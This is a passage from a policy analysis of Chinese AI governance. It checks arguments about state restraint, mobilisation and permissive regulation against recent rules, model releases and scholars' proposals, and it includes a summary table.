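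Mobilisation is harder to judge. In an October 2025 guide, the Cyberspace Administration told government agencies to keep secrets out of AI models that were not cleared to handle them. Irene Zhang infers that some models are cleared for secrets. If so, the state has secure AI systems for its own use, but these could be ordinary commercial models installed on isolated computers. Their existence would not show that the state was building its own AGI.

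### The predictions checked

The record since 2023 matches most of the signs of permission with later limits, and none of the signs that would support restraint.

| Argument | Sign | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Limits on training that also bind the army | Not seen | The main rules cover public services, exports and particular uses |
| Restraint | An official definition of systems that nobody may build | Not seen | The export draft defines powerful models but only limits their transfer |
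| Restraint | Inspections of large data centres to limit training | Not seen | No public programme |
| Against restraint | Leaders describe the danger while the largest training runs continue | Seen | Xi's speech, then Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Mobilisation | A commission of top leaders with power over ministries and companies | Unclear | The Party has a central science commission, but it covers every field |
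| Mobilisation | Companies hand over chips and staff | Not seen | Companies still run their own laboratories |
| Mobilisation | Leading researchers stop publishing or travelling | Unclear | Reports of travel limits, but publication continues |
| Mobilisation | A large rise in state money for general AI systems | Unclear | A 60 billion yuan fund with undisclosed projects |
| Against mobilisation | Companies compete for chips, and researchers publish and change jobs | Seen | Open releases and departures from Alibaba's Qwen team |
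| Permission | Companies keep training more capable models | Seen | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |
| Permission | New rules follow incidents and cover access, release or use | Seen | Export controls after the Manus sale |
| Permission | Fines and licences are more common than closures | Unclear | Licences are routine, but nobody has published a full count of closures |
| Against permission | Officials stop a training run before it does harm | Not seen | No known case |
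| Against permission | A model stays freely available after serious damage | Not seen | No known damage on that scale |

"Not seen" is stronger evidence of absence for some signs than for others. If officials had stopped Alibaba's largest training run, rivals and investors would probably have heard about it, but a secret order to an army laboratory might never become public.

An ethics rule from April 2026 comes closest to a limit on development. Ten government agencies issued it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, and it covers AI research as well as products. But it relies mainly on institutions reviewing their own work, and a company that wants to train a larger model is unlikely to review itself strictly.

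A general AI law could go further. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that such a law was on the national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft had appeared. Scholars have already proposed limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested simple filing for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and in principle no open release for technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to stop companies from publishing models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Both proposals restrict release, so adopting them would be evidence of permission with later limits rather than of restraint.

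No Chinese open-weight model is known to have caused serious damage, so the permission argument has not yet been tested in the hardest case. Schneider suggests that someone with a few million dollars and a grudge against the Chinese government could cause such damage by using AI to steal embarrassing official secrets and publish them. He recalls that in 2012 the *New York Times* reported on the wealth of leaders' families, which changed how officials thought about letting people in China read foreign news. The authorities blocked the newspaper's website within hours, but they would be unable to recall a model's weights once people abroad had copied them.
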